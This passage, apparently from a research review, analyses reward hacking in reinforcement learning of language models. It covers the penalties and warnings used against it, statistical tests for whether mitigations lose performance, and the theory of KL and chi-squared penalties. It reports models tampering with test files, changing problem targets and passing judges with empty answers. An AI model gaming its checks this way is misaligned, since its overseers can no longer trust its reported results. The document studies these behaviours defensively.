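The hack rate alone can't show these differences. Each answer is a solution, a hack or a failure, so if the hack rate is 10%, the other 90% could all be solutions or all be failures. The warnings reduced hacking faster than the penalties did but did more damage to the model's real performance, so a researcher who looked only at hack rates would have preferred the warnings.

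The true reward was not fully held out in every run, however. The penalties depend on knowing which answers are hacks, and Khalifa and colleagues' formula identifies them by R_true. If p is the size of the penalty and every true solution passes the test, the penalised reward is

(1 − p) × R_proxy + p × R_true.

With a penalty of 0.75, the true reward therefore makes up three quarters of the training reward. The measured performance is still real, because an exact arithmetic check is hard to fool, but the result shows what a penalty can do with a perfect hack detector. Khalifa and colleagues note that comparing the returned files with the originals would be enough to detect hacks in this environment, since every hack requires editing a file. Few real tasks offer such an easy test. Filtering also uses the true reward, but only once, on a fixed set of answers before reinforcement learning. The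 warnings and inoculation prompting do not use the true reward in training.

### Hacks nobody has thought of

A measure can exclude only the hacks its designers have considered. If R_true had taken the target from the returned solution.py, it would have detected the disabled test but missed the target changed to 175. The 7-billion-parameter model that Khalifa and colleagues studied almost always tampered with the test file, while a 3-billion-parameter model always changed the problem. Someone who had examined only the larger model could easily have left that gap in the measure.

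Researchers can test a measure by feeding it known hacks before relying on it. Lyu and colleagues submitted 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer to each judge on 471 problems and counted how many it accepted. Some judges accepted certain kinds on more than half of the problems, while another accepted each kind on at most 0.4%.

Researchers should also read a random sample of the answers that pass, as Liu and colleagues did when they found the fake refusals. If 100 randomly chosen passes contain no hacks, the true share among all passes is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. With 200, it is below 1.5%. The sample should include answers from every model compared, and the readers should not know which model wrote each answer. Researchers can also read a smaller sample of failures to see whether the measure rejects correct work, as Lyu and colleagues' checker did with unboxed answers.

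One audit at the start of training is not enough, because the hack a model favors can change during training. For six runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two hacks in the starting model's fine-tuning data. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the rarer hack more often than the more common one. The more common hack spread first in all four. In three of them, the rarer hack began to spread between 10 and 130 steps later and had replaced the more common one by the end of training.

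## Why "no significant difference" does not show that nothing was lost

Two training runs that differ only in their random choices produce models with different scores, even when the held-out reward is perfect. The runs take prompts in a different order and sample different answers, so the models learn slightly different things. When a mitigated model scores a point below its baseline, the cause could be the mitigation or chance. Researchers usually try to separate the two with a significance test. The test cannot show that no performance was lost, although "no significant difference" is easy to read that way.

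### The ordinary significance test

Suppose researchers train five pairs of models. The two models in each pair share a seed, and only one uses the mitigation. The differences in held-out score, mitigated minus baseline, are −3.8, −2.0, −0.7, 0.0 and +1.5 percentage points, with an average of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.9, which estimates how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new seeds.

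The test's null hypothesis is that the average difference over all possible seeds is exactly zero. The researchers divide the observed average by its standard error to get t = −1.11. If the null hypothesis were true and the differences roughly followed a bell curve, five pairs would give a t beyond ±2.776 only 5% of the time. Researchers call a result beyond that limit statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.33, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they cannot reject the null hypothesis.

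The significance cutoff limits how often researchers report a difference that doesn't exist, but not how often they miss a real one. That depends on the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when the true difference has a given size. With five seeds and this much variation, the power is about 70% for a true loss of 3 points and only about 25% for a true loss of 1.5 points. A mitigation that lowers true performance by 1.5 points would therefore be reported as "not significantly different" about three times in four.

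Running fewer seeds makes a non-significant result more likely even when the mitigation does reduce performance, which gives a developer who wants to report no loss a reason to run few. With only two pairs of runs, t has to pass ±12.7 before the difference counts as significant.

### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers have warned about this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount the investigators cared about, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible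 with the data) included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Small studies can also miss an effect repeatedly. Altman and Bland report that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, yet the trials together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Experiments on mitigations could miss a loss in the same way. If ten independent experiments each found a loss of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.9, no single result would be significant, but the combined estimate would be a loss of 1.0 point with a standard error of about 0.3, which is clearly significant.

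Researchers still often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of these articles, the claim rested on a non-significant result. One benchmark of mitigations counts "not significantly lower" performance as a success.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides another example from research on reward hacking. It measured how often coding agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks. Each model ran in its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, which might have caused some of the differences between models. To check this, *BAITBENCH* reran two models in a shared harness. GPT-5.4's hacking rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither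 change was significant, and the paper concludes in the heading over this result that the harness does not explain the differences between models. But the gap between these two models shrank from 20.2 points to 9.0, so the data are compatible with either no harness effect or one that accounts for about half the gap.

Likewise, either chance or lost learning could have produced the 2.6-point gap in Wu and Tang's loophole-free experiment.

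Very large experiments have the opposite problem. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that with enough data, researchers will always reject a null hypothesis of exactly no difference, because two real distributions are never identical. Almost any mitigation changes training a little, so with enough seeds, even an effect of a hundredth of a point would become significant. Whether a mitigation "significantly" reduces performance therefore depends partly on how many runs the researchers did.

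### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would still treat as negligible. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and try to reject the assumption. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the standard method while working at the US Food and Drug Administration, which needed to know whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in the same amount. The two one-sided tests, or TOST, have separate null hypotheses:

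- the mitigation causes a loss of at least the margin;
- the mitigation causes a gain of at least the margin.

If *d* is the average difference, SE its standard error and *m* the margin, the test statistics are

t₁ = (d + m) / SE and t₂ = (m − d) / SE.

With five pairs, each t statistic must reach 2.132 for rejection at the 5% level. If both do, the researchers conclude that the true difference lies between −*m* and +*m*. The mitigation cannot cause both a large loss and a large gain, so at most one rejection can be a mistake. The researchers therefore don't have to split the 5% between the two tests.

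A confidence interval gives the same decision. Researchers compute d ± 2.132 × SE, which is the 90% interval for five pairs, and check whether it lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

The table applies this to four invented experiments, each with five paired seeds and a margin of 1.5 points. The first uses the five differences given earlier.

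| Average difference | Standard error | Significant? | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.9 | No | −2.92 to 0.92 | Inconclusive |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | No | −1.05 to 0.65 | Equivalent |
| −0.4 | 0.12 | Yes | −0.66 to −0.14 | A real loss, but within the margin |
| −3.0 | 0.5 | Yes | −4.07 to −1.93 | A loss larger than the margin |

An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference for either −1.0 or −0.2, although the evidence is very different. In the experiment with an average of −1.0, the true loss could easily be nearly three points. In the one with an average of −0.2, the researchers can rule out losses above about one point. A significant result doesn't show that the loss is large, either. In the experiment with an average of −0.4, the mitigation does reduce performance, but by at most about two thirds of a point.

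Some results fall between these cases. An average of −2.0 with a standard error of 0.5 gives an interval from −3.07 to −0.93, so the loss is real but could be larger or smaller than the margin.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two null hypotheses, that the loss is at least the margin. Researchers reject this hypothesis and conclude that any loss is smaller than the margin if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −*m*. The test sets no limit on gains. For example, a mitigation with an average difference of +1.2 and a standard error of 0.3 has an interval from 0.56 to 1.84. It passes the non-inferiority test but fails the equivalence test, because the gain may exceed the 1.5-point margin.

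The non-inferiority test is the right one for checking whether a mitigation reduces performance, because it doesn't count gains against the mitigation. Mitigations can produce gains by stopping hacks from displacing real learning. The equivalence test checks for change in either direction, so it is useful when any change would be a sign of trouble. For example, a monitor that penalises only hacks should have no effect on a task with no loophole. If it raised performance there, it might be passing information about correct answers into the training reward.

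In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to adjust loudspeaker settings in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated its results and those of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, and the small model scored 0.115 points higher (p = 0.095). Stylianou and colleagues ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25 points rather than treat that p-value as evidence that the models were equal. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, just inside the margin. The result would have been much clearer if the question had been only whether the small model was worse, because the lower end of the interval is above zero.

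### Why adding a power calculation doesn't help

Researchers sometimes defend a non-significant result by arguing that the test had enough power to detect a difference if one existed. Schuirmann examined a formal version of this argument, the "power approach", which had long been standard in drug studies. Under this approach, researchers declare two drugs equivalent if the difference is not significant at the 5% level and they estimate that the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference equal to the margin.

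In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the study has about 12 subjects. With an observed difference of 10 and a standard error of 6, the drugs pass as equivalent under the power approach. With the same difference and a standard error of 2, they fail, because the greater precision makes the difference significant. The two one-sided tests give the opposite results. The imprecise study fails because its 90% interval, −0.9 to 20.9, extends past the margin, and the precise study passes because its interval, 6.4 to 13.6, lies within it.

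The power approach can also wrongly declare equivalence more often than the expected 5% of the time. When the true difference equals the margin, this error rate can reach 6% in a study of this size and 9.6% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies grow.

An imprecise study cannot pass the two one-sided tests. For five pairs and a 1.5-point margin, the standard error must be below 1.5/2.132, or 0.70. The experiment with a standard error of 0.9 therefore could not have shown equivalence, even if the observed difference had been zero. With three seeds, a common number in this field, the standard deviation must be below about 0.9 points.

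### How many runs a study needs

Researchers can work out beforehand roughly how many pairs of runs they need. If σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and the mitigation truly has no effect, a non-inferiority test has 80% power when the number of pairs is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / m².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. An equivalence test needs more, because chance can push the average too far in either direction. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, researchers allow 10% on each side, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282:

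n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / m².

With σ and *m* both at 1.5 points, the formulas give 6.2 pairs for non-inferiority and 8.6 for equivalence, which round up to 7 and 9. The formulas treat σ as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, which raises the requirements to about 8 and 10. The experiment with five seeds had a standard deviation of 2.0, so it would have needed at least 12 pairs for non-inferiority and 16 for equivalence.

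Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. A small true loss also increases that number, because the test has to distinguish the loss from the margin. If the mitigation actually lowers performance by 0.75 points, half the margin, the non-inferiority test needs about 25 pairs instead of 7. Researchers who expect a small loss but don't plan enough runs for it will probably get an inconclusive result.

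Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, then report that it performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used a similar calculation to audit 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and vendors' websites. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough test questions for a 2-point margin, and the eleventh was borderline.

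That result may be slightly too favourable. Singh's formula is for an equivalence test but uses 0.842, where Lakens uses 1.282. If a compressed model truly matches its original, Singh's question counts give about 60% power, and reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions. The audit also considers only the number of test questions, but the number of training runs matters more for a claim about a training method.

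### Why seeds count and prompts don't

The *n* in these formulas counts pairs of training runs. If a study trains only one mitigated model and one baseline, its interval describes only those two models, even if testing them on thousands of problems makes the interval very narrow. Researchers may choose this design because test prompts are much easier to add than training runs. The result can help a developer choose which of the two models to release, but it does not show what the mitigation will do the next time someone uses it.

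Two sources of variation contribute to the standard error. If σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation between prompts, and each pair of models answers *k* fresh problems, then

SE² = (σ_seed² + σ_prompt² / k) / n.

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_seed is 1.5 points and the two models in a pair disagree on 20% of prompts, which makes σ_prompt about 45 points. One pair tested on 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.57 points, and adding more prompts can't bring it below 1.5. Five pairs tested on 200 prompts each have the same standard error of 1.57 points, with a tenth of the testing. With only one pair, the researchers also can't estimate σ_seed, so they wouldn't know how uncertain their result was.

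Treating every answer as an independent observation ignores this variation. With five pairs and 1,000 problems each, a researcher who counted 5,000 independent answers would report a standard error of 0.63 instead of the correct 0.92. The intervals would be about a third too narrow, so some mitigations would pass that should not.

Singh measured variation from both the choice of seed and the choice of test questions for two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to decide how to round a model's parameters. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five seeds to select the sample text, and tested them on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed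 from one seed to another, so a researcher who used only one seed could have found either method better.

Reinforcement learning results may vary even more, because each run generates its own training data. Whether a run finds a particular hack can depend on chance. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, for example, models learned to exploit one judge in only one of three runs. The differences between pairs may then be close to zero for most seeds and very large for a few. The t limits and the planning formulas assume a bell curve, so they are unreliable for a handful of such runs. Researchers should report every seed's result as well as the average, and the number of runs in which each hack appeared.

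Most studies test all models on the same problems. Differences between seeds then show how much the training method's results vary, but the overall result may depend on that particular set of problems. Researchers can use a statistical model that includes both sources of variation. Stylianou and colleagues used one to account for variation among listeners and requests, but all the ratings of their own system came from one trained model. Their result therefore supports a claim about that model but doesn't show whether the training method would reliably produce another one as good.

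### What pairing adds

Pairing reduces the variation that seeds cause. If two runs start from the same model and see the same prompts in the same order, some of their good and bad luck is shared and cancels in the difference. If both groups of runs have standard deviation *s* and the correlation within pairs is *r*, the standard deviation of the differences is

σ = s × √(2(1 − r)).

If *s* is 2 points, σ is 1.5 with a correlation of 0.72 and 2.83 with no correlation. The uncorrelated design would need about 3.6 times as many runs for the same power.

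Pairing also works for test questions. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, Singh found that the two typically disagreed on 12% of questions. At that rate, a researcher who compares the two models' answers question by question needs 1,855 questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, compared with 7,722 for one who ignores the pairing.

In reinforcement learning, a shared seed may cancel less random variation than researchers hope. Once the mitigation changes one update, the models begin to write different answers and their training diverges. Outcomes can vary even when the model and starting conditions are the same. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified robot control model three times from each of several hundred starting scenes. In 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task, some attempts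 succeeded and others failed. They paired their comparisons by scene and kept the three attempts together when they calculated intervals, so that repeats of one scene did not count as independent evidence.

### Choosing a margin

The choice of margin should be justified by the task. Schuirmann leaves it to experts in medicine and drug development rather than to the statistician. For a mitigation, the natural reference point is the improvement that training was meant to produce. In the earlier invented example, hack-free training raised the model's score from 20% to 34%. A margin of 1.5 points is about 11% of that gain, so a mitigation that passes has preserved at least 89% of it. If training had raised the score by only three points, a mitigation could remove half the gain and still pass with the same margin.

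Researchers can use earlier runs to estimate the gain, decide what fraction of it they could accept losing, and set the margin in points before the main experiment. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) uses similar reasoning in an example from physiology. If a drug weakens a muscle, and earlier work shows that explaining the weakness would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, researchers could set the margin at 0.1, because a smaller change could not fully explain the weakness.

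Sheng and colleagues show how to report a less demanding margin. They tested whether a trained correction system and a simple scripted movement improved the robot's success rate equally, to within 5 percentage points. They based this margin on how much results varied between rounds of the same evaluation, and they point out that it equals 37% of the only improvement they detected. "Equivalent" in their study therefore means that they could not distinguish the methods on the benchmark. When an interval included zero but extended past the margin, they reported "no difference detected" rather than equivalence.

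Other ways of choosing a margin are weaker. Stylianou and colleagues justified their 0.25-point margin by comparing it with half the standard deviation of the ratings, a common rule of thumb that would have given 0.44. Their margin is fairly strict by that convention, but the spread of the ratings does not measure how large a difference listeners would care about. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest difference their study has enough power to detect. For a mitigation, this would give the least careful studies the widest margins. The five-seed experiment with a standard error of 0.9 would get a margin of more than two points. Lakens argues that such a wide margin at least makes the study's weakness obvious.

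A margin should be the largest loss that researchers would ignore, rather than the largest they would accept. Developers might accept losing four points of performance to stop a model from sabotaging its tests. That is a reason to use the mitigation, but the four points are still a loss. Small losses can also add up. Four mitigations that each lower performance by just under 1.5 points would each deserve to pass, yet together they could lower it by nearly six, so developers who combine methods need to test the combination.

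### Choosing the margin afterwards

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make any mitigation pass, because they can always pick a margin beyond the end of the interval. In the experiment with an average of −1.0, the interval extends down to −2.92, so a researcher could decide that a three-point loss is negligible and report non-inferiority. The test's 5% error rate then no longer holds. Adding seeds until the test passes, or leaving out runs that "failed", has a similar but weaker effect.

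Singh found that none of the 16 claims about compressed models had a margin set in advance. Ten were expressed only in words such as "negligible", and six included a number that came from the evaluation itself. The choice of margin also changed the audit's result. Singh's first analysis used the planned 2-point margin and found that one of 12 claims rested on too few test questions. Singh then reinterpreted the plan and took each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the count to five. After excluding one of these claims for another reason, Singh published a count of four, but withdrew it ten days later because a measured difference is not a margin anyone had set. With the 2-point margin restored, the count was again one, out of 11.

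Publishing the margin before training removes this freedom, and a few training studies have done so. If researchers did not set a margin in advance, they can still report the average difference and its interval, but they should not describe the result as a passed test. Readers can compare the interval with whatever loss they consider negligible.

### Arbitrary margins, intervals and probabilities

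One objection to these tests is that margins are arbitrary. Two reasonable people could choose margins of one point and three points for the same mitigation and reach opposite conclusions. Tomek and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective but argue that stating and justifying it opens it to criticism. A researcher who writes "no meaningful loss" without a margin has also judged the size of the loss, but nobody can check that judgement. Disagreement about the margin matters less when researchers publish each seed's result, since anyone can then repeat the test with a stricter margin. A developer who wants to release a mitigation still has a reason to prefer a generous margin, so a margin chosen by someone with no stake in the result is more convincing.

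Researchers should always report the confidence interval, which provides most of what an equivalence test does. The 90% interval leads to the same decision as the test and also shows how large the loss might be. Intervals from −1.6 to 0.2 and from −9 to 7 both fail a 1.5-point test, but the second is compatible with a much larger loss. Researchers still need a margin to decide whether a loss is small enough to ignore and to calculate how many runs a study needs. They can also publish a wide interval and still write "no loss" in the summary, as the investigators in the trial of treatments for bleeding veins did.

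Liu and Gandy report that the two one-sided tests procedure often has low power. Statisticians have developed more powerful versions, but Lakens judges the improvement too small to justify the extra complexity. The extra power is unlikely to matter much when most of the uncertainty comes from having only a few seeds.

Bayesian methods give a more direct answer: the probability that the loss exceeds the margin. Researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution for the size of the effect before the experiment, and update it with the data. If the prior treats all effects as equally plausible, the experiment with an average of −1.0 and a standard error of 0.9 gives a 30% probability that the true loss is more than 1.5 points. For the experiment with an average of −0.2 and a standard error of 0.4, the probability is under 2%. These probabilities are easier to use in a decision than "inconclusive"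 and "equivalent".

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, distinguishes methods for showing that there is no meaningful effect from methods for showing that there is no effect. The first group includes equivalence tests, confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals. The second includes Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect of exactly zero with how well they fit some range of other effects. The first group is usually more relevant to mitigations, since few people would expect a change to training to have exactly no effect.

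The prior can strongly affect the answer when there are only a few seeds. Suppose a researcher believes before the experiment that the mitigation does little, and gives a loss of more than one point only about a 2% chance. With that prior, the probability that the loss in the −1.0 experiment exceeds 1.5 points falls from 30% to under 1%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, so anyone who makes a Bayesian claim of no loss should also report the result under a prior that a sceptic would accept.

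## How a KL penalty changes true reward, in theory

Measuring how much a KL penalty reduces true reward takes many training runs, but part of the effect can be derived from the training objective. For any proxy reward, reference model and β, a short formula gives the model that penalised training would ideally produce.

### The best model under the penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the proxy reward. Training tries to maximise

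Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The maximum is at

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its reference probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

The proof is short, and both *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) give it. Because r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one, and the objective becomes

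β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximizer. The argument requires Z to be finite.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, writes the result as

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

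If two answers earn the same proxy reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds relative to each other are the same as in the reference model for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* applies this to pass/fail checkers. On each prompt, the share of hacks among accepted answers is the same at the optimum as in the reference model, however strong the penalty is.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model responds to a prompt with a correct answer with probability 0.30, a hack with probability 0.01 and a wrong answer with probability 0.69. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The table shows the optimum when the hack earns 1, when it earns 1.5, and when it earns 0 because the loophole is closed.

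| β | Correct, hack earns 1 | Correct, hack earns 1.5 | Hacks, hack earns 1.5 | Correct, no loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 70% | 29% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 79% | 14% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 6% | 76% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 3% | 54% |

When a hack earns a reward of 1, the KL penalty only does harm. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 cuts the share of correct answers from 95% to 53%, while hacks remain 1 in 31 of the accepted answers. The hack rate among all answers falls from 3.2% to 1.8%, but only because fewer answers are accepted.

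When the hack earns 1.5, a moderate penalty helps a great deal, but a strong one is harmful. The odds of a correct answer against a hack are 30 × exp(−0.5/β), so hacks outnumber correct answers once β is below about 0.15. As β falls, an answer becomes more probable as long as its reward exceeds the model's average reward, and less probable after that. The share of correct answers therefore peaks at a β of about 0.30, when the average proxy reward reaches 1, the reward for a correct answer. Below that β, the proxy reward keeps rising because hacks replace correct answers. True performance therefore rises and then falls, as Lambert describes.

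The last column separates the learning lost to the penalty from the harm the loophole still causes. With no loophole and no penalty, the optimum would be 100% correct. At β = 0.3, the penalty lowers correctness by 8 percentage points and the loophole lowers it by another 13. At β = 1, the penalty lowers it by 46 points and the loophole by only 1.

A hack rate averaged over many prompts can change even when hacks and correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose a second prompt has reference probabilities of 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.09 for a hack. Before training, hacks make up 24% of the accepted answers to the two prompts together. As β approaches zero, the model's answers to both prompts are always accepted and the hack rate rises to 47%, although the odds of a hack versus a correct answer on each prompt stay the same. A stronger penalty would lower this hack rate but also the probability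 of a correct answer on both prompts.

### When a penalty should help

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on. In each row below, β is the value that gives the most correct answers, which a developer could find only by measuring true performance.

| Change to the example with a hack reward of 1.5 | Best β | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 79% |
| Hack earns 1.1 | 0.17 | 94% |
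| Hack earns 3 | 0.85 | 49% |
| Reference model hacks 0.01% of the time | 0.16 | 99% |
| Reference model hacks 10% of the time | 0.60 | 47% |
| Reference model is correct 3% of the time | 0.29 | 26% |
| Reference model is correct 60% of the time | 0.34 | 90% |

A KL penalty can raise true performance only if some hacks earn more reward than honest answers. It works well if those hacks are rare in the reference model, because a β small enough to allow most of the learning still suppresses them. It works poorly if the reference model seldom finds correct answers, because their probability must then rise almost as much as that of the hacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly argues that divergence penalties in general need a good enough reference policy or proxy reward. Otherwise, a strong penalty limits true performance and a weak one lets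 the policy exploit the proxy.

### A guarantee for correlated proxies

The worked example uses the true reward of every answer, which developers rarely know. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee from a weaker assumption, that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the behaviour of the reference model. Their bound uses a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

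χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

For any model that gives only answers the reference model could also give,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

The gains are relative to the reference model, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward across the reference model's answers. After scaling, the part of the proxy that true reward does not explain has variance 1 − ρ². Moving away from the reference model can raise this part's average by at most the square-root term, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in true reward.

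In the example with a hack reward of 1.5, the correlation is 0.95 because the hack is too rare to lower it much. At β = 0.3, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 44 percentage points in correct answers, and the actual gain is 49. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 13 points, and the actual loss is 13. A high correlation before training therefore does little to prevent a loss of true reward if training moves the model far enough from its starting point.

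Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², with λ equal to σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²), so a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. But for every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy beats the reference policy on both proxy and true reward, yet the bound is never above zero. Staying at the reference policy is then an optimum of the penalised objective, so a penalty that rules out hacking can also remove the incentive to improve on the reference policy.

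### Chi-squared against KL

If a hack rises from 1% to 83% of answers, its probability grows 83-fold. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.4, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. A chi-squared penalty can therefore be small for modest changes in probability and still prevent a rare answer from dominating.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16.

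| Penalty weight | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

In both columns, as in the worked example, weak penalties allow severe hacking, scores peak at intermediate penalties, and strong penalties leave scores at or just below the starting level. The best chi-squared score is only 0.13 above the best KL score, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. The penalties differ more clearly in how easy they are to tune, since chi-squared beat the reference model at five of the nine weights and KL did so at two. Even at the best KL weight, one of the five runs hacked, and GPT-4o mini preferred that run's answers to the reference model's only 12%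 of the time.

In tasks with many steps, the effect of a penalty also depends on what it compares. A penalty on actions compares the choices two policies make in the same situation, while an occupancy penalty also compares how often they end up in each situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, yet let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

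The next table gives the share of the gain from training on the true reward that each penalty achieved at its best weight.

| Environment | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Glucose | −3% | −8% | 81% | 86% |
| Grid world | 18% | 14% | 37% | 124% |

In the glucose simulator, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy had a far larger effect than switching from KL to chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that no penalty in a broad family of action-based penalties, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. Action and occupancy penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

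Occupancy penalties can also fail to separate hacks from improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe starting policy, a policy that hacked, and a policy trained on the true reward in each of four grid worlds. It then checked whether any weight on a chi-squared occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. When the policies sometimes acted at random, such a weight existed in 6 of 10 runs in one grid world, 4 in another, 3 in a third and none in the fourth.

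The 30% figure comes from a tomato-watering task, and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty achieved 124% in the same kind of task. Their reference policy had learned from the true reward but took a random action 10% of the time, so it was already close to a good policy. That may explain much of the difference.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward's errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

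Suppose the probability that an answer from the reference model has an error above t is 1/t³. A model could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise give answers with errors above 1,000. This would raise the average error by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gave answers with errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the average would rise by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

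The model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. No value of β prevents this inflation of the proxy reward, and the formula for the optimum does not apply because Z is infinite. A chi-squared penalty does limit the inflation when the errors have finite variance, by the same inequality used in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

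By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero, if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed and true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, any penalty could be weakened to improve true performance.

That result requires the errors to be independent of true quality. Suppose the errors average zero at every quality level, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Selecting for very high proxy reward then picks mostly middling answers with large errors, and the average true reward returns to that of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why true reward falls in RLHF experiments even though the reward models they tested appear light-tailed.

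They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for ordinary model-written answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A language model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors could exist. A pass/fail checker cannot have this problem, because its rewards are bounded.

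### Estimating the cost before training

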